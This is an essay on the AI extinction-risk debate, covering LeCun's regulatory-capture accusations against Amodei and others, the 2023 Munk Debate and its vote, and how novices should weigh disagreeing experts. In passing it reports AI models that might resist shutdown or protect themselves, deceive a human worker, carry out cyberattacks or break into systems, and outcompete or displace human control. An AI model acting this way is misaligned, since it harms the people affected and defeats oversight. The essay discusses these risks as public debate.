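Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, only just misses statistical significance and is what the critics would have predicted, but it didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. The figures published for Study 3 imply that the true effect there probably lies between −0.18 and +0.40, so a drop as big as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. The studies aren't perfectly comparable, because half the participants in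 Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen harm, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is too preoccupied with extinction to notice other harms.

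Still, the study tested only five headlines read in one sitting, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. The control group read nothing, so any increase might come partly from reading any kind of bad news about AI. No one seems to have independently replicated the study.

The bigger limitation is that a participant can give both kinds of risk a nine out of ten, while ministers have limited time and research funders have limited money. The complaint may really be about ministers and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, makes this distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance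 agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Whether the warnings distract institutions from present harms depends on whether the institutions' total attention to AI is fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a week on present harms from AI, and the warnings lead it to run three on extinction. If it still runs only ten articles on AI, coverage of present harms falls to seven. If the warnings make AI a bigger story and it now runs fifteen, coverage of present harms rises to twelve. A survey of readers can't show which happened.

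LeCun has since added another kind of harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he said a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take jobs and cause human extinction. This is plausible, but it is an impression and he gave no figure. Whether the distress counts against the warnings also depends on whether they are right, since accurate warnings can cause distress too.

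### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun urged the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers who believed in AI's power and reliability to speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments, VentureBeat reported. In one, Bengio challenged LeCun on safety, governance and the risks of open-source AI platforms. He feared that bad actors would misuse powerful systems, or that a system might come to protect itself at people's expense. LeCun thought open-source collaboration was how humanity would keep control, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*.

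LeCun questioned the motives behind the warnings on 29 October, when he wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as DailyAI reported. He said that if their fear-mongering succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He expected those companies to be on the American West Coast and in China, and to control what everyone reads and watches.

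Ng made much the same accusation in an interview with the Australian Financial Review the next day. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), Best of AI's summary of the interview, reports that he agreed AI should be regulated but objected to the direction regulation was taking.

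Safety rules could put small companies and open models at a disadvantage. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $10 million before anyone may release a powerful model. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay, but one with $5 million could not. A law that made developers answer for later misuse would most affect open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off those who misuse it, but a developer who has published the parameters can do neither.

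Hinton replied to Ng on X that his leaving Google to speak freely about the existential threat didn't fit the "big-tech conspiracy". LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open models.

The word "inadvertently" makes this a different accusation from the one against the three executives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers welcomed them because they sold more illegal liquor when the shops were shut. In LeCun's version, Hinton and Bengio are the Baptists and the laboratory heads are the bootleggers. Hinton's resignation doesn't answer this accusation, because it doesn't question his sincerity. But any benefit to the laboratories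 doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that drink was harmless.

Hinton's departure from Google is also weaker evidence than it once seemed. Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025) reported that in July 2025 he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that being able to talk more freely was a benefit. He added that you can't take a company's money and not be influenced by its interests. Whatever his reason for leaving, though, he has continued to warn for more than three years with no Google salary at stake.

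Bengio answered LeCun in an interview on 2 November, saying that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows" and that it was dangerous to tell people, without strong evidence, that there was no problem. He said they agreed that human-level AI could be anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. He also shared the fear behind LeCun's accusation. According to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk and said governments should listen to independent voices as well as technology companies.

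Ng's charge that large companies were exaggerating the risk fits some leading laboratories much better than the industry as a whole. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had dismissed such fears for years. Hinton said in 2025 that many people in big companies were downplaying the risk in public, and named Hassabis as an exception.

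### LeCun's charges against Amodei

LeCun has since aimed his accusations mainly at Amodei. When a user of the social network Threads asked about Amodei, LeCun, who was still at Meta, called him a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on human-level AI. LeCun suggested two explanations, that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or that he had a huge superiority complex and thought only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI. The Decoder reported that, in the same exchange, LeCun called Amodei "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems.

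In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. After US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

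LeCun went further in the interview that Forlini published on 1 October 2026, calling Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also called effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has devoted much of its money and effort to existential risk, "super toxic". Amodei denies being an adherent. LeCun noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder close to the movement. He said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it". He described Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

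These charges are hard to reconcile. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his warnings and isn't using them to trick people. Warnings that are terrible marketing would also be a strange way to make money. Yet in May 2026 LeCun had told people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Capacity reported. LeCun could reconcile some of this by arguing that warnings that scare off customers might still impress legislators, and that Amodei can profit from warnings he sincerely believes. But LeCun would then have to drop the accusation of dishonesty or direct it at someone else.

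Amodei does not seem to have answered the October remarks directly, but he has answered the same charge from others. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 because it supported a California transparency law. Amodei replied that the law only affected companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and left startups alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. That is a good answer to the charge about startups but a weaker one to LeCun, since Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models at the time, was far above the threshold.

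Amodei was more specific about open models in July 2026, writing in a blog post that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" (quoted by Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). He wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models before release. He declined to sign an industry letter defending open models because he disagreed with its claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. So LeCun is wrong if he thinks Anthropic has asked for a ban, but he is right that its proposals would make open models harder to release. If the tests included resistance to misuse, an open model might well fail, because anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards.

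In August the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed an American backlash against AI, especially against data centres. Amodei answered that his messages had been about equally divided between risks and benefits, and blamed the backlash on a long-standing "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. He said that equating regulation with regulatory capture was a Silicon Valley shorthand, and that many people elsewhere see regulation as a constraint on corporate power. Sacks replied that wealthy industries often get governments to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Regulation can work in both ways, so the dispute can only be settled by looking at particular rules. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that take some advantages away from the largest laboratories and leave smaller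 ones more room, according to Arab48 (2026).

One of Anthropic's proposals is awkward for him. A leaked draft bill from the company, discussed in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, would have overridden much state law on AI. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that it also seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. A bill like that would protect Anthropic from regulators, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of regulatory capture than anything in the extinction warnings.

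### The share sale

When LeCun spoke to Forlini, Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it an obvious reason to look powerful. But on 12 September, when the company was already preparing the share sale, Amodei had called on the industry to slow AI development. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might postpone it or lower the valuation. A company that wanted only a high share price would hardly have called for a slowdown then.

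In the draft prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI, and said its models might resist being shut down. Reuters had seen the document, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves if investors sue. But they do mean that Anthropic told investors much the same as it tells legislators.

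Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, says the sale went ahead in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and presents it as the result of a long campaign to spread fear and rig the rules. The price can't show whether that is right, because some investors might have paid more for a company that sounded less worried, and others might have paid for the power that the warnings imply.

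In late November, Amodei turned the charge on rival executives who champion human control of AI, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and saying they repeat the slogan without doing anything different in their products. The remark appears in an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

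### What the dissenters stand to gain

LeCun's interests were at least as plain as Amodei's. At the time of the quarrel he was a vice president and the chief AI scientist at Meta (Complexity Digest, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), which had released its Llama models for anyone to download that July. Strict rules on open models would have hurt Meta more than almost any other company, and he was publicly arguing against the fears that might lead to such rules.

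LeCun's interests changed when he founded AMI Labs, which *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes as building world models for industry. He now needs investors and customers to believe that LLMs are a dead end and that his alternative will be controllable. A slowdown of the whole field would be bad for a young, unproven company. Rules aimed only at LLMs might help him, but he has not called for any.

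Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, and DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses. Young companies save money by building on open models and can least afford to comply with complicated rules. Courses sell better when people are excited about AI than when they are afraid of it. His interests are mixed, though, because in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

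Mitchell has much less at stake. She is a professor at an independent research institute with no AI product to sell. Her reputation as a sceptic would suffer if AI turned out to be as capable as the optimists say, but that is a small interest compared with a share in a company.

Bengio, also a professor, helped found the Canadian startup Element AI and advised Microsoft. Governments now fund his nonprofit LawZero, and that funding would be hard to justify if AI weren't dangerous. But he began his warnings two years before LawZero existed, so the money can't be why he started. Hinton sold his company to Google for $44 million in 2013, Fortune (2023) reported, and his retirement leaves him with perhaps the fewest commercial ties of the three laureates.

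In most of these cases the interest may have followed the belief. Someone who thinks AI could be lethal is more likely to found a safety company or nonprofit, and someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end is more likely to found a company like AMI Labs. An outsider who sees that a person's opinions match their income can easily mistake the income for the cause of the opinions.

### How much a motive should count

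A motive matters because it makes a statement less informative. Suppose an honest expert would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The expert's warning is then four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Now suppose there is a chance $s$ that the expert is speaking strategically, and a strategist issues the warning 90% of the time whatever the truth. The ratio becomes

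$$\text{ratio}=\frac{0.8(1-s)+0.9s}{0.2(1-s)+0.9s}$$

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous should raise that to about 31% after hearing an honest expert warn of it. If there is an even chance that the expert is a strategist, who would give the warning whether or not AI is dangerous, the warning is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and the listener should go up to 15%. If the expert is certainly a strategist, the listener should stay at 10%. The numbers are invented, but in this model a motive can at most cancel the testimony. A profit motive would therefore not turn Amodei's warning into evidence that AI is safe, or LeCun's reassurance into evidence that it is dangerous.

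Testimony also matters less when people can check a claim for themselves. Anthropic's mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the week the company went public, when it had good reason to want impressive news. That motive hardly matters, because the proof passes the Lean checker regardless of who wrote it or what they own. Anyone can likewise work through the steps of Russell's coffee machine argument and disagree with one of them. But few people outside Anthropic could examine the evidence behind its cyberattack report, so LeCun was entitled to ask what the company stood to gain.

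Sincerity is harder to establish. One approach is to look at what people said before they had the interest. Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. LeCun was mocking the idea of a machine takeover in the same year, long before Llama or AMI Labs. Both men seem to have held roughly their present views before they had those interests. LeCun has also kept his views since leaving Meta, as Hinton did after leaving Google.

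Another approach is to look for choices that a strategist wouldn't make. Amodei responded to Calvin's criticism by listing some of Anthropic's, including filtering out biological questions very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and giving 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Calvin listed choices of a different kind, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that no longer commits the company to stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Zvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks circumstances forced the company to make several of them.

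Amodei pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. He is right, and this is a weakness of the capture charge. If critics can explain caution as a way to impress regulators and recklessness as a way to beat competitors, nothing Anthropic does could count as evidence against the charge. But the claim that the company is sincere is equally hard to disprove if its defenders can explain every retreat as necessary to stay at the frontier. Calvin's list is compatible with a sincere belief that others would build the same thing less carefully, and also with having little sincere belief.

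What people say in private is harder to explain away. An Anthropic slide from several years ago, which Axios obtained, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This strongly suggests that someone there took superintelligence seriously, although it shows more hope than fear. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun regards such distress as a sign of paranoia, and he may be right, but people don't seek counselling in order to lobby.

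The share sale allows a better test of whether Anthropic's warnings are self-interested. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Any long pause would leave it paying for machines it wasn't using, and shareholders would see the loss every quarter. A week after the sale, Amodei still said that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. He risked little by saying so, but supporting a binding limit that delayed Anthropic's own next model would be very expensive for the company, and LeCun would find that support much harder to dismiss as lobbying.

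## The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, four months before they quarrelled on Facebook about open-source AI, LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides in the Munk Debates, a series of public debates run by a Canadian charity. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The audience voted before and after the speeches. The dissenters won under the organizers' rules, but the vote is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone.

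Bengio's partner was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter that March. LeCun's partner was Mitchell, who had already debated a nearly identical motion with Stuart Russell on the Munk podcast in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, told Mitchell beforehand that the organizers had chosen the word "existential" because it set a high bar. On stage he used Bostrom's definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential. Killing 1% of humanity would be a catastrophe but might not count as existential. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), each speaker had six minutes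 to open and then gave a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

### The speeches

Tegmark spoke first. According to Video Highlight's summary of the recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the damage people can do with technology has grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and that superhuman AI would continue the trend. He described three ways this could end in disaster, as he had to Griffiths just before the debate, when The Hub (2023) interviewed all four speakers. An AI might pursue a goal that differs from ours and destroy us as a by-product, as people have wiped out species by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone like a mass shooter might order an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or AI might outcompete people. Companies run by AI would beat those with human chief executives, and the same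 would happen with armies and governments, until people were neither in control nor economically useful.

LeCun's guardrails would not prevent this last danger, because every machine in the story might obey its owner. When Griffiths raised the loss of human control in the discussion, the opponents replied that people had adapted to writing and calculators without becoming helpless. The proponents argued persuasively that machines that replaced muscles had left people with mental work, but a machine that was better at both physical and mental work would leave them no way to compete.

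In his opening, LeCun repeated his familiar points about objective-driven AI, open-source development and the turbojet. His best rebuttal was that engineers would first build a system about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved, and only then build a cleverer one, so nobody would face a superhuman machine without warning. Tegmark had already objected in his opening that such gradual refinement works for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence.

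LeCun was more candid about his own design in the interview. He said he had found a potential solution to the safety problem, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said he had a solution and so wasn't worried. He also called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, by June 2028.

He cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, to show that people give up technologies that turn out to be too dangerous. But Orion is an awkward example for someone who trusts engineers to stop by themselves, because governments helped end it by negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

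Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason why people couldn't build something as intelligent. He thought this might take anywhere from a few years to a few decades. Computers would then have an advantage, because they can share what they learn almost instantly. He told Griffiths that once such machines were widely available, it was "almost certain" that somebody would misuse them or give them badly chosen instructions.

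His best rebuttal, aimed at LeCun, was that anyone who proposes a way to make AI safe has accepted that there is a problem to solve. He also addressed the complaint that a science-fiction scenario can't be disproved, any more than a teapot floating between the planets can. He replied that there is no evidence for the teapot but plenty that AI is becoming more capable.

Mitchell rejected each of the scenarios. She argued that a malevolent superintelligence was unrealistic for the foreseeable future, and so was a well-meaning one that misunderstood its instructions, as in Russell's climate story. The proponents answered that a more intelligent machine wouldn't automatically care about people, and that a more intelligent Hitler would only have done more harm.

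She took terrorists more seriously, and told Griffiths that a bad actor using AI was "the only plausible" scenario. But she argued that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online, and that an attack on humanity would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. This was her strongest point, since stories about extinction often leave out how people would fight back. It works less well against Tegmark's third scenario, in which institutions hand their decisions to machines.

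Mitchell also corrected a popular story, reported in The New York Times, that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him. She had found that a person suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in, because GPT-4 couldn't use the web. Her correction was fair, but it is reassuring only about systems that need a person to carry out their plans, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later didn't need one.

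### Two incompatible cases against the motion

The table summarizes where the four stood, mostly following von Wendt.

| | Is superintelligence foreseeable? | Would it seek power? | How likely is catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Yes | Yes | More than 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes, perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Yes | Likely enough to prepare for |
| Yann LeCun | Yes, though important parts are missing | No, because engineers will make it docile | About as likely as extinction by an asteroid |
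| Melanie Mitchell | No | No, because AI has no will of its own | Negligible |

Von Wendt originally gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI. He had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. If the chance of superhuman AI were 10–50% and one such AI in ten led to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 1–5%.

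LeCun and Mitchell contradicted each other on whether superintelligence is foreseeable. LeCun explained to Griffiths how engineers would build superhuman systems step by step. Mitchell told Griffiths she saw no evidence that AI would become capable or autonomous enough to replace everything people do. Byrnes took LeCun to mean that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years by some route other than LLMs, and Mitchell to mean that LeCun's own research programme would fail too.

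A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), quotes Mitchell's warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI" and says that LeCun doesn't seem to share this view. Its author would have preferred a second opponent who agreed with LeCun that advanced AI is easy to make safe, and who could argue for that.

Someone on stage compared the situation to sailing towards a waterfall. Bengio was worried about the waterfall, and Mitchell doubted that there was one. LeCun thought the crew could work out what to do when they got closer.

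The two cases can still support each other, because this kind of disaster requires both that superintelligence arrives and that people fail to control it. Suppose a listener gave Mitchell an even chance of being right, and thought LeCun's engineers would succeed four times out of five if she was wrong. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, the low end of Tegmark's estimate. To reach the negligible risk that both opponents claimed, the listener would have to be almost certain at least one of them was right.

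The motion didn't specify how likely a threat had to be. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Von Wendt recalled that Tegmark put the risk from an asteroid, which LeCun had used as a comparison, at one in 100 million. By Tegmark's standard, LeCun had therefore conceded the motion, even though their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million. But hardly anyone would ordinarily call a one-in-100-million chance a threat, so two people in the audience could have agreed about the danger and voted differently.

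### Five ways of talking past each other

Byrnes, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, blamed all four speakers for some of the confusion. He identified five ways in which the two sides were arguing about different things.

Byrnes first discussed whether "risk" means the danger before or after people have dealt with it. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread through a modern city, but the fire chief thinks about it constantly, which is partly why it rarely happens. Byrnes considered this a minor confusion, but the distinction seems more important than that because Bengio's best rebuttal depends on it. LeCun can accept that there is a problem and still deny the motion if "threat" means the danger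 left after engineers have done their work.

The speakers also kept changing the subject to when dangerous AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, neither of which the motion mentioned. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was especially annoyed with Bengio, who he thought had come close to conceding that the worry only makes sense if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio doesn't seem to believe this. He had told Griffiths that "even if it was 20 years into the future, I would be worried", because societies take so long to respond, as they have with climate change.

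The debate also mixed up policy with the question of whether the danger exists. The proponents wanted companies to prove that powerful systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. But someone can believe in the danger and still oppose a particular policy. Byrnes, for example, thought the risk was very big but was weakly against a ban on large training runs. *Munk Debate on AI* says the organizers should have picked a motion about policy, such as whether researchers should release the most advanced models openly. LeCun and Bengio would have disagreed about that just as sharply, and the audience would have known what it was voting on.

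Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that one could equally call climate change a distraction from obesity. He also pointed out that her argument assumes the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, the risk deserves attention even if that takes attention away from other serious problems.

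His remaining complaint was that both sides made real arguments in a way that also suggested who the sensible people were. He thought this was probably good for winning a debate and bad for getting at the truth. He didn't give examples, but Mitchell's comparison with vaccines would be one. She said that restricting AI because of unfounded speculation would do harm, as restricting vaccines for such reasons would. The two sides disagreed about whether the speculation was unfounded, and the comparison likened Bengio to people who oppose vaccines. Tegmark's progression from rocks to nuclear weapons helped his side in a similar way, because the audience was thinking about bombs before he had said anything about how AI works.

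### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. When asked, 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths thought could be a record for the series.

The audience voted by phone, but the system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands instead, couldn't see a clear winner and provisionally called it a draw. The organizers then emailed a ballot to every ticket buyer. The first result was 61% for and 39% against, and the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points and a win for the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell. They won because the winner is the side that gains votes, although almost two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

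Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the swing as 4 points. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for example, the fall would be 3.8 points, but the published percentages, 67 and 64, would differ by only 3.

### What three points can show

A difference between two votes can arise by chance if each vote captures only some of the people whose opinions matter. If we treat the votes as independent random samples of $n$ people each, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation, is

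$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{n}+\frac{0.64\times0.36}{n}}$$

Nobody seems to have published the number of votes. With 1,000 votes in each poll, the standard error of the swing is about 2.1 points. Researchers usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they take it seriously, so a 3-point swing would not be enough. With 2,500 votes in each poll, nearly the hall's capacity, the standard error is about 1.3 points and 3 points would just be enough. The 6-point swing first reported would have been enough with either number, so people who saw only the early result had more reason to think that opinion had shifted.

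The formula also doesn't account for people voting in both polls, as many probably did. If the same 1,000 people voted both times and the only change was that 30 of them switched from "for" to "against", the standard error would be only about half a point. A 3-point change would then be good evidence of a real shift.

Who answered the email could matter more than any of this. Suppose 2,500 people voted at the start, 1,675 (67%) for the motion and 825 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 38% of the supporters and 44% of the opponents returned the ballot, about 1,000 votes would come in, 64% of them for the motion. Opponents might have been a little keener to reply if they felt that their side had done better than expected. The bias could also have gone the other way and hidden a larger shift. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people sitting behind the stage, who are visible in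 the video, and found almost a tie, but they were a small part of the audience and could see how their neighbours were voting.

Even a real shift wouldn't prove that the opponents had argued better. Suppose every listener had a 10% chance of switching sides, whatever their first vote. The proponents would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, so their share would fall from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the official result of 64%. Yet neither side would have been more persuasive. The scoring favours whichever side starts behind, because the bigger side has more votes to lose.

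Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals give just the net swing. If 10% of the audience had moved against the motion and 7% had moved towards it, the swing would still have been 3 points, but 17% would have changed sides.

### Why the opponents might have persuaded people

Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased towards the proponents, and he had expected them to win easily. He skipped to the end of the video and saw that they had lost ground. His explanation, which he calls highly speculative, is that the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell helped their side. Mitchell dismissed the whole subject, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and that some things must not be done with it. This made LeCun look like the reasonable person in the middle, and undecided listeners may have chosen him for that reason.

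He also thought Mitchell's arguments were easier to follow. Almost everybody has heard that people have always feared new technology and that the media exaggerate, but it takes longer to explain why a machine might resist being switched off because it wants to fetch coffee. He recommended that the proponents introduce the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence at the start next time. He also recommended that they bring someone with more extreme views, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, so that Bengio would look moderate.

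This is a plausible account of how the debate felt, but von Wendt acknowledged that the difference might be random and then assumed that it wasn't. He is also too generous to his own side when he contrasts the proponents' arguments with the opponents' rules of thumb. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Tegmark's history of weapons was a rule of thumb as well. Von Wendt replied that Tegmark had used it to prepare the audience and not as an argument, but he had criticized Mitchell for doing something similar.

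Another commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. They agreed with the pair that AI would probably help with other existential risks and that intelligent people tend to be less interested in power, and they admired LeCun for making a concrete prediction about LLMs. They regretted that the organizers had invited Tegmark, who they thought argued very poorly, appealing to authority and demanding that the other side prove there was no danger.

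Yet this commenter came away more worried. LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with, while Bengio had made a few good points that were new to them, such as that LLMs had worked much better than most people expected, which leaves less time to adapt. That is a sensible way to respond to a debate, and it means that a vote on who changed more minds depends partly on which arguments the audience had already heard.

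## How much one laureate's dissent should offset two endorsements

The audience in Toronto heard the arguments, but most people know only that two of the 2018 laureates are afraid of AI and the third isn't. A respected researcher who endorses a claim, through a public statement or signature, lends it credibility and helps people who can't judge it themselves. When an equally eminent colleague contradicts the endorsers, those people have to decide whom to trust.

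The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and other ratings by people able to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

### What a novice can find out about the laureates

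A novice can sometimes check an argument directly. Following Russell's coffee machine argument, for example, requires no knowledge of how to train a network. But a novice can't tell whether engineers will find penalties that still work on a machine much cleverer than they are. For such cases Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone debates well. This test doesn't separate the laureates, because when LeCun argued with Russell and Bengio in 2019, each side answered almost every point the other made.

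LeCun, Hinton and Bengio share a Turing Award for the same body of work, so credentials don't separate them either. Hinton's Nobel Prize also rewarded his research on neural networks, so it mostly recognizes the same achievement. LeCun and Bengio both lead organizations that depend on their views, while Hinton has little at stake.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer predicted one correctly. The laureates share one outstanding success, having worked on neural networks for decades while much of the field considered them a dead end. Their forecasts of what the networks would do, and when, have been less impressive. Hinton expected too much too soon when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five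 years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. LeCun expected too little when he said no model could learn from text that an object moves with the table under it. So did Bengio, who was long convinced that superintelligence was far away and changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

None of the three laureates has a track record of predicting extinction, and waiting would hardly give them one. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and LeCun's estimate of nearly zero. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's credence in LeCun's estimate should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because Hinton also thought survival was likely.

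### Expert in what?

Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. The laureates are experts on neural networks in this sense. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what companies will release, how governments will react, and how a machine more capable than its makers would behave. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs could say how big the explosion would be, but this didn't make them experts on whether deterrence would work.

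Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes a similar point from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Yampolskiy says that AI researchers usually know one branch of the field well, and that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He uses this argument against sceptics, but it applies equally to Hinton and Bengio.

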